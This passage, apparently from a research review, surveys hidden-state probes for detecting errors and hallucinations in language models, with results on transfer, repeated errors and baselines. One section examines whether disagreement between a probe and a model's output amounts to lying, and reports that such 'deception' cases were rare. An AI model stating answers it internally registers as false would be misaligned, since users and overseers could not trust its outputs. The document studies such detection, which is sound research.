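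Gains were much larger in some groups of questions. When Mistral-7B-Instruct mostly repeated one wrong answer to a trivia question but gave the right one at least once, accuracy rose from 11% to 53%. Such figures deserve less weight because assigning a question to that group requires already knowing the correct answer. When the model was mostly right, the probe was 89% accurate, compared with 99% for a vote.

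The researchers conclude that a model may encode the correct answer and still produce a wrong one. The Blaenavon case fits this, but their probe was trained on thousands of marked answers. The result therefore shows that a trained classifier can use information in the hidden states to rank answers, not that the model itself had ranked Blaenavon first.

### Failure to transfer between skills

If models had one general signal of truth, a probe fitted on trivia should also work on mathematics. The researchers fitted probes on each of the ten datasets and tested them on the other nine. Most AUROC scores were above 0.5, as earlier studies had found. However, the researchers scored the probes generously, counting a reversed signal as a success, so an AUROC of 0.3 became 0.7. The transferred probes rarely beat a simple output-side measure that requires no training, the lowest raw score among the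 exact answer tokens.

Probes transferred better between tasks that called on similar skills. They transferred to some extent among three datasets of factual recall, and among three of common-sense reasoning. The researchers infer that models have several separate, skill-specific signals of truth. But models may have a shared signal, while a probe fitted on one dataset relies on features peculiar to that dataset. Either way, a working detector requires answers marked right or wrong from the kind of task it will be used on.

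### Detection before the model answers

The probes at the end of the question scored between 0.72 and 0.82 before the model had written anything. A warning at that point lets a system look up the facts, decline, or pass the question to a stronger model before it generates a bad answer. Kadavath and colleagues made the same kind of prediction with P(IK), but they retrained the whole model to do it.

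It is less obvious what such a probe should predict, since there is no answer yet to be right or wrong. Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, define the target as the model's expected error over its own possible answers:

risk(x) = Σ_a p(a | x) · wrong(a)

In this formula, x is the question, p(a | x) is the probability that the model gives answer a, and wrong(a) is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Suppose a model gives the correct birthday a probability of 0.3 and seven wrong dates 0.1 each. Its most probable answer is correct, so the usual method would label the question 0, for no error. The formula gives 0.7, because a sampled answer will be wrong 70% of the time.

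Because it is impossible to add up every possible answer, Miftakhova and Zaytsev sampled ten per question and used the share of wrong ones as the training target, which they call a soft target. On average this share equals the true risk, but with a true risk of 0.7, an estimate from ten samples is typically off by about 0.14. They acknowledge that the estimate also depends on how the answers are marked. If the program that checks answers makes systematic mistakes, the targets will be systematically wrong however many samples they draw.

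They also changed how the probe reads the question. Their baseline averaged the final-layer hidden states of all its tokens. An attention probe takes a weighted average instead:

h = Σ_j α_j h_j, with α_j = exp(q·h_j) / Σ_k exp(q·h_k)

The list q is trained along with the probe, and it gives more weight to the tokens that help predict errors. A linear probe then turns h into a risk between 0 and 1.

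The tests covered five open-weight models of up to about 9 billion parameters. Before the model answered, the attention probe with soft targets scored 0.69 to 0.86 on SQuAD, whose questions are based on Wikipedia passages. It scored 0.66 to 0.82 on Natural Questions, which come from Google searches, and 0.59 to 0.75 on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The best probes that also used the answer scored 0.80 to 0.88 on SQuAD and 0.68 to 0.75 on HotpotQA. Question length and the model's own stated confidence both performed close to chance in most cases.

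Soft targets raised the score by 0 to 0.08 over ordinary labels. Attention usually added more, raising the score from 0.59 to 0.77 for Qwen2.5-7B on SQuAD. That comparison is not quite even because the baseline always used the final layer, which is often not the best one.

In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a random forest, a classifier that combines many decision trees, on the hidden state at the first token of the answer. Across six models, it predicted whether the answer would be right with about 75% accuracy on both TriviaQA and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam.

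That figure is less impressive for some models than for others. Gemma 2 9B answered most TriviaQA questions correctly, so predicting "right" every time would have been 73.5% accurate. The classifier reached 78.5%, with an AUROC of only 0.62. It was more useful for Qwen 2.5 7B, where it reached 78% against 57% for the constant prediction, with an AUROC of 0.77. For Llama 3 8B on TriviaQA, asking the model for its confidence after it answered worked better than using its hidden states, with an AUROC of 0.78 against 0.65.

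### Long answers

Most of these tests involve checking a single answer. But a page of medical advice may contain forty claims, three of them false, and a single score for the whole page would be of little use.

Han, Band and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Factuality Probes Detect Hallucinations in Long-Form Natural Language Generation*, use a second language model to break an answer into short statements, each making one point. They run each statement through a model, save the model's hidden state, and fit a probe to labels from an automatic fact-checker, which is needed only for training. Using open-weight models of up to 405 billion parameters, they report performance comparable to methods that draw many samples, with as little as a hundredth of the computation.

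Splitting text into claims takes time and requires a complete sentence. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) avoided this by scoring every token as the model produces it. They focused on entities such as names, dates and citations, because these have clear boundaries and a false claim usually contains one.

To get labels, the team had models write long answers to thousands of prompts about biography, law, science and other subjects. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each entity in the answers and marked it as supported, not supported or lacking sufficient information. A human checker agreed with Claude on 84% of 50 entities. In a second check, the team planted 904 errors in paraphrased Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 81% of them and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities.

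A false entity may contain correct tokens, so labelling all of its tokens as false would be misleading. In "born in 2002", for example, perhaps only the final "02" is wrong. The training therefore came to require at least one token in a fabricated entity to score high and every token in a genuine one to score low. In testing, each entity received the score of its highest-scoring token.

On long answers from Llama-3.3-70B, a linear probe scored 0.87, while a version of semantic entropy adapted to long text scored 0.71. Semantic entropy samples several answers, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they spread. Training small additions to the model's weights along with the probe raised the probe's score to 0.90. These additions can change what the model writes, so the training included a penalty for such changes.

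These scores measure agreement with Claude's labels, which are biased. Obeso and colleagues counted an entity as fabricated when Claude found insufficient information about it, so a real but obscure person could get the same label as an invented one. The probe may therefore partly detect obscurity. If so, the score of 0.87 would overstate how well it detects fabrication. Random mistakes by Claude would instead make the score understate the probe's accuracy, because even a perfect probe would disagree with the mistaken labels.

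Both teams found that their probes also worked on text from other models. Han and colleagues used the hidden states of small open-weight models to check the output of other models. This approach could extend probes to commercial models whose internals are closed. But the small model has no access to the hidden states of the model that wrote the text, so part of what these probes detect must be in the text itself.

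### Whether elaborate probes help

Researchers have proposed many detectors more complicated than a linear probe. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, argue that much of this complexity is unnecessary. They used Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B with three datasets of paired examples, in which a model reads a ready-made factual response and a ready-made false one. They averaged the hidden states of each group and took the difference:

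δ = mean(h for false responses) − mean(h for factual responses)

This difference is the mean shift, δ. Scoring each response only by how far its hidden state lies along δ gave an average AUROC of 0.83. A strongly regularised linear probe on the full hidden state reached 0.95.

The gap between the two can arise even with only one signal of falsehood. Suppose number A in the hidden state rises with both falsehood and the topic, while number B rises only with the topic. B is useless on its own, but subtracting it from A gives a cleaner signal of falsehood. Unlike scoring along δ, a linear probe can make such corrections. When Lee and colleagues used a standard method that estimates these correlations cautiously and corrects for them, the score rose to 0.92, closing about 73% of the gap.

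Removing the mean shift δ from the hidden states reduced detection to 0.50. The paper presents this as proof that the mean shift is necessary, but for linear probes the result is close to a mathematical certainty, because without a difference in averages, every linear probe gives both groups the same average score.

Lee and colleagues built twelve alternatives to the linear probe, including some that tracked changes across layers, and none beat it. A small neural network on the same hidden states came within 0.002 of the linear probe. Azaria and Mitchell's network, which uses weaker regularisation, scored 0.92. Averaging linear probes from the best five layers raised the score by only 0.002. Lee and colleagues also tested several published detectors and found them much worse, but they note that some were designed for text that a model generates itself.

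In a small test with 817 TruthfulQA examples, a probe on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.94 on paired examples. But when the mean-shift direction from those examples was applied to answers the model had generated, the AUROC was 0.48, slightly worse than guessing. The directions for different datasets were also nearly perpendicular, with a cosine of about 0.12. In this test, each dataset had its own simple direction, and the one that detected falsehoods in text the model read did not help detect falsehoods the model generated.

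In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues had found a milder version of this problem. They trained probes on hallucinations produced by models and on hallucinations that people created by editing reference texts. The probes did well on the kind they were trained on, reaching 95% of their best performance by the fourth layer, but those trained on edited hallucinations did poorly on the ones models produced.

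Lee and colleagues' alternatives all used hidden states that the model had already computed. In *Prompt Embedding Probes (PEP)*, Mrykhin and Malykh (2026) changed the hidden states by adding a few lists of numbers to the model's input, usually at the beginning, as though they were extra tokens. They trained these lists together with a linear probe and left the model's weights unchanged. This training was in effect a search for a prompt, not necessarily made of words, that would make errors easier for the probe to detect.

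They compared this with an ordinary linear probe on models' own answers to trivia, school mathematics (GSM8K) and medical exam questions (MedQA). Each cell gives the AUROC of the linear probe, then of the prompt-embedding probe:

| Model | TriviaQA | GSM8K | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 0.77, 0.79 | 0.82, 0.88 | 0.51, 0.52 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.76, 0.86 | 0.78, 0.84 | 0.70, 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.76, 0.87 | 0.70, 0.78 | 0.74, 0.84 |

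The improvement was statistically reliable in every case except the smallest model on MedQA. In eight of the nine cases, a prompt-embedding probe run before the model answered beat the linear probe run afterward.

Some of the gain may come from a weak baseline. Mrykhin and Malykh fitted their linear probes with a regularisation setting that Lee and colleagues also tried. When Lee and colleagues used a much stronger penalty, the average score of a probe at the best layer rose from 0.935 to 0.957. An improvement of that size would explain some, but probably not most, of the 0.11 gain for Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA. The two studies are therefore compatible. Changing the hidden states used as input can improve a well-fitted linear probe a good deal, as choosing the exact answer token did, even though a more complicated classifier adds little.

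The extra accuracy requires much more training time. Lee and colleagues could score every layer and fit their probes in about 35 seconds on 5,000 examples. Training a prompt-embedding probe took about 85 minutes for Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA and 27 hours for Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, because every training step runs the language model again. The prompt-embedding probe also transferred to new datasets only slightly better than the linear probe. When Mrykhin and Malykh trained on two of the datasets and tested on the third, using Gemma 3 12B, the prompt-embedding probe scored between 0.52 and 0.63 and the linear probe between 0.51 and 0.57.

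## What the signal tracks and what it adds to the output

Researchers usually train an error probe on labels that record only whether each answer was right. The probe can therefore use anything in the hidden states that correlates with correctness. It may track whether the answer is true, what the model believes, how uncertain the model is, how familiar it is with the subject, or a cue specific to the dataset. These five agree on most test questions, so researchers cannot tell from a high AUROC which one a probe tracks. The five differ in some cases, including many of the errors that a detector would be most useful for catching.

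### Five things a probe could detect

In this research, a model's belief is the answer it treats as correct. It differs from the truth whenever the model has learned a misconception. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that kept answering "aluminium" when asked for the lightest widely used structural metal. The right answer is magnesium, but many blogs and informal articles make the same mistake. A probe for truth would flag "aluminium", but a probe for belief would not, because the model treats that answer as correct.

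*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) deliberately targets what a model believes. The method takes multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly under honest conditions, and finds the average difference between the hidden states for the correct and wrong options. On a new question, it treats the option furthest in the direction of this difference as the one the model recognises as correct. But the model's belief matches the truth on every question used to find the direction, so those questions cannot show whether the direction tracks belief or truth.

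A probe can also be right where the language model has no belief. *Revealing economic facts* (2025) reports that a linear model fitted to hidden states with a few dozen labelled examples often estimated statistics more accurately than the language model's text output, especially less common statistics. The linear model may have combined information that the language model represents about a place, such as its region or wealth, into an estimate that the language model never formed.

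Uncertainty describes how a model spreads probability over possible answers. A model that guesses among dozens of birthdays will sometimes guess correctly, and a probe for uncertainty would still flag that answer. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that differences between hidden states follow this spread. A probe that tracked the spread would score a wrong answer the model often gives above one it seldom gives. The hypothesis cannot explain why the probe in *LLMs Know More Than They Show* scored Blaenavon, which the model gave once in 30 attempts, above Caerleon, which it gave 29 times.

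Claude 3.5 Haiku recognised Andrej Karpathy's name but credited him with a paper he did not write, so familiarity with a name does not guarantee a true answer. If internal states mainly reflect recall, as Cheang and colleagues argue, this is a general problem.

A dataset cue can substitute for all four. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) asked models for identifiers from two public catalogues of computer-security weaknesses and attack techniques, and counted an answer as an error if it contained an identifier that did not exist. Models invented some of the same identifiers repeatedly, so a classifier given only the identifiers reached an AUROC of 0.983. It could achieve most of that performance by learning which strings were fake. A probe could do the same, since the hidden state at an identifier also depends on which identifier it is.

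### Why probes and outputs disagree

A probe sometimes marks a statement as false when the model's output presents it as true, and some researchers have compared such cases to lying. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, looked for other explanations in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, two early open-weight models. In one example, a model asked whether Sting is a police officer gave "yes" a high probability, perhaps because he sang in the band The Police, while a linear probe on the model's hidden states favoured "no".

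The team sorted disagreements between the output and the probe by how confident each was. They use "confabulation" more narrowly than usual, for cases where the output is confident and wrong while the probe is unsure. In "deception" (their quotation marks), both are confident and only the probe is right. In heterogeneity, the output does better on some questions and the probe on others.

The deception pattern was rare on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, and on SciQ, a set of science questions, which suggests that lying doesn't explain the disagreements there. On both, the output was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. Only CREAK, a collection of true and false claims, produced many cases of this pattern, and the models' own answers on it were barely better than chance. Liu, Casper and colleagues think a better prompt would probably have changed that result.

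Most of the probe's lead came from better calibration on uncertain answers. On SciQ, GPT-J's answers were 84.1% correct and the probe's were 88.6%. A weighted average of the two reached 90.5%, so each contained information the other lacked. The comparison also favoured the probe because only the probe had labelled training examples. After fine-tuning on correct question-answer pairs, GPT-2 XL's answers beat the original model's probe by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 on CREAK, but fell 1.7 points behind it on BoolQ.

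Both models are much weaker than current ones, so deception may be more frequent now. But a disagreement between a probe and an output is weak evidence of lying until someone has ruled out poor calibration.

### Statements a model neither believes nor disbelieves

Most truth probes have two possible verdicts. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that a model can be in three positions towards a statement φ, depending on how much support its stored knowledge K gives to φ and to the opposite of φ:

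- true if P(φ | K) ≥ ζ
- false if P(not φ | K) ≥ ξ
- neither if both fall below their thresholds, ζ and ξ

They wrote thousands of statements about cities, medicines and words. For the third position they invented names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", which no model could have learned anything about. They tested probes on 16 open-weight models with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters. Two-way probes often confidently classed the invented statements as true or false, even with an added procedure that let them abstain. Models fabricate where they lack knowledge, so a two-way probe may be confidently wrong in the cases where a user needs a warning.

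A three-class probe that examined every token in the statement, instead of only the last, did much better. The directions it found for "true" and "false" were not opposites, so they did not lie on a single axis. Steering along its "true" direction raised the probability of the correct ending relative to a random ending, by nearly three times as much as steering with a simple mean-difference probe. The direction therefore seems to affect the model's output.

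The probe could have distinguished the third class, "neither", by familiarity alone, because every "neither" statement contained invented names and every true or false one contained real names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their use of invented names to stand in for what models don't know needs further checking.

They also object to training probes on human knowledge. "The city of Bissau is in Congo" is false, but a model may never have learned about Bissau. A probe trained to call the statement false then learns a fact about geography, or a proxy for one, instead of the model's position. This is a serious fault in a probe for belief. It matters less for an error detector, whose users want to know whether the answer is true, but training on human knowledge makes the detector depend on whoever supplied the labels.

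### Errors that repeat in every sample

Tan and colleagues tested detectors on errors like the aluminium answer. They took a model's most probable answer to each question and sampled 15 more. They called a wrong answer a self-consistent error if all 15 samples had the same meaning as that answer. Larger models in the Qwen2.5 and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied between samples than smaller models did, but about as many self-consistent errors, or slightly more.

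For each kind of error they built a separate dataset, with equal numbers of errors, so that probes had the same amount of training data for both. These are the AUROC scores for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Detector | SciQ, repeated errors | SciQ, varying errors | TriviaQA, repeated errors | TriviaQA, varying errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.85 |
| Model's own probability of "True" | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.80 |
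| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Probe | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Semantic entropy was bound to fail on repeated errors, because it relies on variation between samples and these errors were selected for not varying. Its score can fall below 0.5 because correct answers sometimes do vary. Scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54 across the four models tested.

The probe also did worse, but it still clearly outperformed the other detectors. This is some of the best evidence that hidden states contain more than uncertainty, since a probe that tracked only the spread of answers would have failed along with semantic entropy. The size of the probe's advantage is less certain, because it was trained on labelled examples of repeated errors and the other three detectors had no training.

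Not all repeated errors are popular misconceptions. Tan and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-7B with five other models. It shared at most 28.7% of its repeated errors with any of them, and only 5.4% of its trivia errors with Llama 3.1 70B. If most of the repeated errors came from falsehoods widespread on the web, models trained on similar text would probably share more of them. Some look like confusions between related ideas, such as answering "new moon" instead of "full moon" when the Earth is between the Moon and the Sun.

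### Confident errors from misleading text

A model can also repeat a falsehood from its prompt. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B who the president of the United States was. It answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when it was trained. When they stated in the prompt that an "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model named Oliver Trump instead, with higher raw token scores than for its first answer.

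For a larger test, they had another model rewrite the supporting passages for 3,000 questions so that each passage pointed to a plausible wrong answer. They sampled 15 answers per question from three models and selected the questions that a model mostly got right without a passage and mostly got wrong with the false one. On these questions, the researchers' measure of uncertainty, computed from the highest raw token scores, stayed low and became more concentrated in all three models, though one would hope for it to rise.

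The models' low uncertainty was partly justified. The researchers' prompt for supplied passages told them to answer strictly from the passage, and a model can be rightly confident about what a passage contains. Because the error is in the passage itself, a detector of the model's uncertainty would miss it. A detector of the model's beliefs might also miss it if the model has accepted the passage's claim for the length of the conversation.

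Zhou and colleagues also trained probes, but they report scores only for questions without misleading passages, so the results do not show whether a probe would have caught the Oliver Trump error. Hidden states helped most on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The best probe for each model beat the best output-side measure by 0.14 to 0.15 there, compared with only 0.01 to 0.04 on TriviaQA.

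### How much depends on the baseline

A probe's advantage depends heavily on what it is compared with. In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) averaged the difference between the hidden states for correct and incorrect answers to fifty multiple-choice questions. On new questions, they picked the answer furthest along the resulting direction. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, this was 10 to 32 percentage points more accurate than using token probabilities across five models. For detecting individual wrong answers in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the direction had an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for token probabilities.

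The baseline scored each candidate answer separately, by the average log-probability of its tokens. The model might have chosen better if the prompt had listed all the options together. The 0.693 measures how well the direction worked, but its lead over the baseline's 0.578 is weak evidence of how much hidden states add to the best use of the output.

The direction's lead was largest on TruthfulQA, at 38 to 52 points, perhaps because popular falsehoods get higher token probabilities there. If so, the direction could help detect misconceptions that models have learned. But it was also trained on fifty TruthfulQA questions, and true answers in that collection may differ from false ones in style, for example by rejecting the premise of the question. In the three smaller models, a direction trained on science questions improved TruthfulQA accuracy by only 5 to 13 points, compared with about 38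 to 45 for one trained on TruthfulQA.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the directions for science questions, biology questions and TruthfulQA were nearly perpendicular, with cosines mostly below 0.17. They inferred that models represent correctness in several separate ways. But in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the science direction raised accuracy on biology by 20 points even though its cosine with the biology direction was below 0.16, which weakens that inference. The biology direction did not raise accuracy on biology, probably because there were too few biology examples to estimate it well. Noise in an estimated direction pushes its cosine with any other direction towards zero, so a low cosine can result from a poor estimate as well as from separate representations of correctness.

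### The gain over everything in the output

Li and colleagues designed their study to measure what hidden states add once a detector already uses the rest of the available information. They define the gain as

Δ = AUROC(output-side information + hidden states) − AUROC(output-side information)

Their output-side baseline has five blocks:

1. the answer itself, meaning the identifier or the chosen letter
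2. its surface form, such as its length and layout
3. the text of the answer
4. token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples, plus the model's stated confidence on the identifier task
5. the prompt

The researchers combined the blocks by stacking: a separate linear classifier turned each block into one score, and a second-level classifier learned how much weight to give each of the five scores. To test hidden states, they added a sixth score, from a linear probe at about 70% of the model's depth, and kept everything else the same. They trained the second-level classifier only on scores for examples that the first-level classifiers had not been fitted on, because otherwise it would have given too much weight to the block whose classifier overfitted most.

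The open-recall task asked for identifiers of security weaknesses and attack techniques. The multiple-choice task used questions about cybersecurity. The table gives the AUROC for each combination:

| Model and task | Output side | Hidden states alone | Both | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, open recall | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 | 0.002 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, open recall | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 | 0.004 |
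| Qwen2.5-7B, multiple choice | 0.820 | 0.829 | 0.849 | 0.029 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice | 0.747 | 0.792 | 0.806 | 0.060 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, multiple choice, with its full response in the baseline | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 | 0.039 |

All five gains were statistically distinguishable from zero. The last two rows differ because Llama usually explained its choice and the original baseline left out the explanation. Including it removed a third of the apparent gain. Removing block 4 from Qwen's multiple-choice baseline raised the gain to 0.257 but made the combined detector worse, so a large gain can be a sign of a poor baseline.

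The open-recall gains look negligible partly because the baseline was almost perfect. Qwen's was 0.989, so the gain could be at most 0.011. Hidden states closed about 14% of the remaining gap for both models on open recall, and 16 to 17% on multiple choice when the baseline included the full response. The tenfold difference between gains of 0.004 and 0.039 therefore mostly reflects how much room each baseline left for improvement.

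The open-recall baseline was also unusually strong because the training and test sets shared many identifiers. Li and colleagues kept all answers to the same prompt together when they split the data, but the same invented identifier could appear under different prompts and so end up in both sets. They could not estimate how well any detector would do on identifiers absent from training. Hidden states might add more for those identifiers, since memorising strings would not help. The task also accepts any real identifier, even the wrong one for the weakness in question, so it tests only whether an identifier is invented.

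Running the model on a separate statement that each identifier exists made better use of the hidden states on open recall. This improved the probe alone from 0.944 to 0.978, but the gain over the baseline was still only 0.004, so most of what the improved probe detected was already in the output.

Two other studies find a large overlap. In Carmichael's *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026), controlling for output confidence removed an average of 60.3% of the raw probe signal across 14 models, and the remainder depended on a model's architecture and training. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), hidden states predicted correct answers at most about three percentage points better than the best prompt-only baseline, a difference within the noise. The same study points out that a model's hidden states must encode whether it will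 refuse, since the model makes that decision itself. But they need not encode whether an answer is correct, because that also depends on the world.

This evidence supports the argument's second premise, that a probe adds to the output, but the gain is usually modest. It is probably larger for misconceptions and repeated errors, where output-side confidence is least informative, but those cases lack a baseline as thorough as Li and colleagues'. Probes can be useful in practice even when the gain in accuracy is modest, because on multiple choice the hidden states alone matched or beat all five output-side blocks together, and block 4 required several sampled answers per question.

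### Whether it is self-knowledge

One model's hidden states can work well for detecting errors in another model's answers. They should work poorly if hidden states reveal errors because a model registers its own unreliability. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) gave finished answers to an "observer", a model that had not written them, and fitted a linear probe to the observer's hidden states. Six other models had written the answers from supplied source passages, and human annotators had marked claims that the passages did not support.

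Probes on four observers, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, scored 0.879 to 0.894 on 2,700 test answers. Leaving one of the six writers out of the training data lowered the score by about 0.02. The observers scored only 0.418 to 0.728 when the researchers asked them directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported. As in the GPT-J study, this comparison favours the probe, which was trained on 15,090 labelled answers. A conventional text classifier trained on the same collection scored 0.864, so the probes' advantage over it was at most 0.03. Averaging the classifier's score with that of the best probe gave 0.924, which suggests that they catch partly different errors.

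The observer could compare each answer with the source passages, so it needed no information about the internal state of the model that wrote the answer. The test also checks whether the passages support an answer, not whether the answer is true. If a passage claims that Oliver Trump won an election, an answer that repeats the claim is fully supported even if the claim is false.

Tan and colleagues tried adding a second model on questions without passages. They ran each answer through it, trained a probe on its hidden states, and took a weighted average of that probe's score and the original probe's, choosing the weights on separate data. For Llama 3.1 8B's repeated errors on SciQ, this raised the AUROC from 0.79 to 0.87. For Qwen2.5-7B's repeated errors on TriviaQA, a second model with 3 billion parameters raised the AUROC only from 0.866 to 0.871, but Llama 3.1 70B raised it to 0.951. The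 larger model presumably helps because it knows more of the answers, so it should help least with falsehoods that both models learned from the same kind of text.

A test for self-knowledge would have to compare a model's hidden states with those of an equally capable model processing the same question and answer. Kadavath and colleagues' experiment with two 12-billion-parameter models comes close, and the part of the signal specific to each model was only about six percentage points. Much of the rest may reflect how hard the question is or how plausible any model would rate the answer. Another model can supply that shared part, but it will miss errors that its own hidden states do not distinguish from correct answers.

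## Whether a detector works on errors it was not trained on

An error probe learns from answers that someone has marked right or wrong, but people most need a detector where nobody has marked the answers. A company may want to check a chatbot's replies in a language where it has no fact-checkers, or on a task users started requesting last week. If it already has marked answers to the questions people ask, it can often look up the correct answer or use the marks to retrain the model. A detector's practical value therefore depends largely on transfer, meaning how well it works on material unlike its training set.

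A change of distribution occurs when people use a detector on material that differs from what it was trained on. Suppose a company trains a probe on English trivia, where its model gets 20% of answers wrong, then runs it on Arabic questions about tenancy law, where the model gets 60% wrong. The language, subject, typical answer length and error rate have all changed. Any of these changes can alter the hidden states in ways unrelated to errors, or make the old warning threshold unsuitable.

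Some changes between training and testing have little effect on a probe's performance. In *HACK* (2025), probes trained on hallucinations from one style of prompt and tested on another scored within 5% of probes trained on the second style. Probes also keep working when a different model has written the text, and Obeso and colleagues found that probes on larger models were consistently better at this. But neither change affects the subject of the questions or the skill they require.

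### New languages and subjects

In *CrossHallu*, Alansari, Alkhorasani and Luqman (2026) tested changes of language and of question set separately. They had six open-weight models answer TruthfulQA questions in English and in an Arabic translation, then added HalluScore, a separate set of questions for testing hallucination in Arabic. GPT-4o marked the answers. The detector was a small neural network that used token probabilities and measures of how much the hidden states and attention changed between layers. It is therefore not a pure hidden-state probe, although the hidden-state measures were the most informative in most settings.

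Each cell gives two AUROC scores on the same test set, the first for a detector trained on that dataset and the second for one trained on the other dataset named in the heading.

| Model | Arabic TruthfulQA (other: English) | English TruthfulQA (other: Arabic) | HalluScore (other: Arabic TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.67, 0.66 | 0.57, 0.72 |
| Aya-23-8B | 0.76, 0.73 | 0.83, 0.57 | 0.80, 0.86 |
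| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71, 0.67 | 0.70, 0.60 | 0.76, 0.71 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.79, 0.63 | 0.72, 0.66 | 0.69, 0.70 |
| ALLaM-7B | 0.65, 0.51 | 0.70, 0.57 | 0.64, 0.55 |
| SILMA-9B | 0.79, 0.43 | 0.70, 0.44 | 0.63, 0.66 |

A detector trained on Phi-4-mini's English answers performed no worse on its Arabic answers. One trained on SILMA's English answers did worse than guessing on its Arabic answers. A company without Arabic answers marked right or wrong could not tell whether its own detector would work on Arabic.

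Alansari and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining. Multilingual models seem to represent the two languages in overlapping regions of hidden-state space, with less overlap in ALLaM and SILMA, which their developers optimised for Arabic. This can't be the full explanation, because Aya is also multilingual and its detector's score still fell from 0.83 to 0.57 when it went from Arabic to English.

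For four of the models, a detector trained on Arabic TruthfulQA did better on HalluScore than one trained on HalluScore itself. The researchers suggest that TruthfulQA gives a cleaner signal. Another reason may be that the models got too few HalluScore questions right. Phi-4-mini's reported scores imply that it answered only about 9 of the 206 test questions correctly, so a detector trained on HalluScore would have had few right answers to learn from. Having so few right answers in the test set also makes the AUROC imprecise.

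In *MULTIHALUDET*, Alvi, Sayeedi and Sayeedi (2026) studied languages much rarer in training data. They translated two English datasets into French, Bangla and Amharic, ran the ready-made answers through a language model, and built a detector from statistics of the model's hidden states across many layers. With Mistral-7B on the HaluEval dataset, the detector scored 0.98 in English, 0.96 in French, 0.89 in Bangla and 0.79 in Amharic. The best rival method fell further, from 0.95 in English to 0.62 in Amharic. They attribute the decline to the language model, which recalls few facts in Amharic. If that is right, detectors based on hidden states work worst in the languages where models make the most errors.

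These figures may not measure transfer. Alvi and colleagues did not tune the language model for each language, but they do not clearly state whether they trained the detector only on English answers. Their other dataset takes its right answers from TriviaQA and its wrong ones from Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, so a detector could score well on it just by recognising Gemma's style.

### Reasoning that goes off track

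A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, switching between approaches along the way. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) splits this reasoning at words like "wait" and "alternatively", into pieces that each contain an intermediate answer. It uses Gemini 2.0 Flash to extract each answer and mark it right or wrong, then trains a small classifier to predict whether the answer is right from the hidden state at the end of the piece. A linear probe was often enough.

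The table shows the AUROC for R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained on reasoning generated by DeepSeek-R1. GSM8K, MATH and AIME contain mathematics problems and are listed from easiest to hardest. KnowLogic contains logic questions.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| GSM8K | – | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| MATH | 0.83 | – | 0.76 | 0.63 |
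| KnowLogic | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.81 | – |

Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH, and less well between mathematics and logic. A probe can also rank answers well on a new test while giving inaccurate probabilities. The probe trained on logic ranked AIME answers as well as the probe trained on AIME did, but its expected calibration error was 0.31 instead of 0.10. A company that kept its old threshold would flag far more or far fewer answers than it intended. The AIME scores are rough, though, because that test had only 30 problems.

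Zhang and colleagues also tried to predict whether an intermediate answer would be right before the model had written it. On MATH, the probe's accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through a piece, 69% halfway and 79% at the end. About 77% of the intermediate answers were right, so always predicting "right" would have been about as accurate as the probe at its best. This comparison slightly understates how well the probe works, because its training gave extra weight to wrong answers, which tends to lower plain accuracy.

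*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* reports an even earlier signal. In Qwen2.5-3B, a probe on the first step of a written solution scored 0.79, close to the 0.80 for the full solution in that test. A classifier using only the first step's words scored 0.59. With 89 examples, the probe's 95% confidence interval was 0.63 to 0.84.

An early warning might reflect only how hard the question is, which the question's text could also reveal. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) examines this in models that pass their hidden states through the same layers several times. On 599 questions, hidden states 48 tokens into the reasoning gave an AUROC of about 0.76, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on word frequencies in the question and those 48 tokens. But the paper concludes that hidden states do not beat every text-based method across questions.

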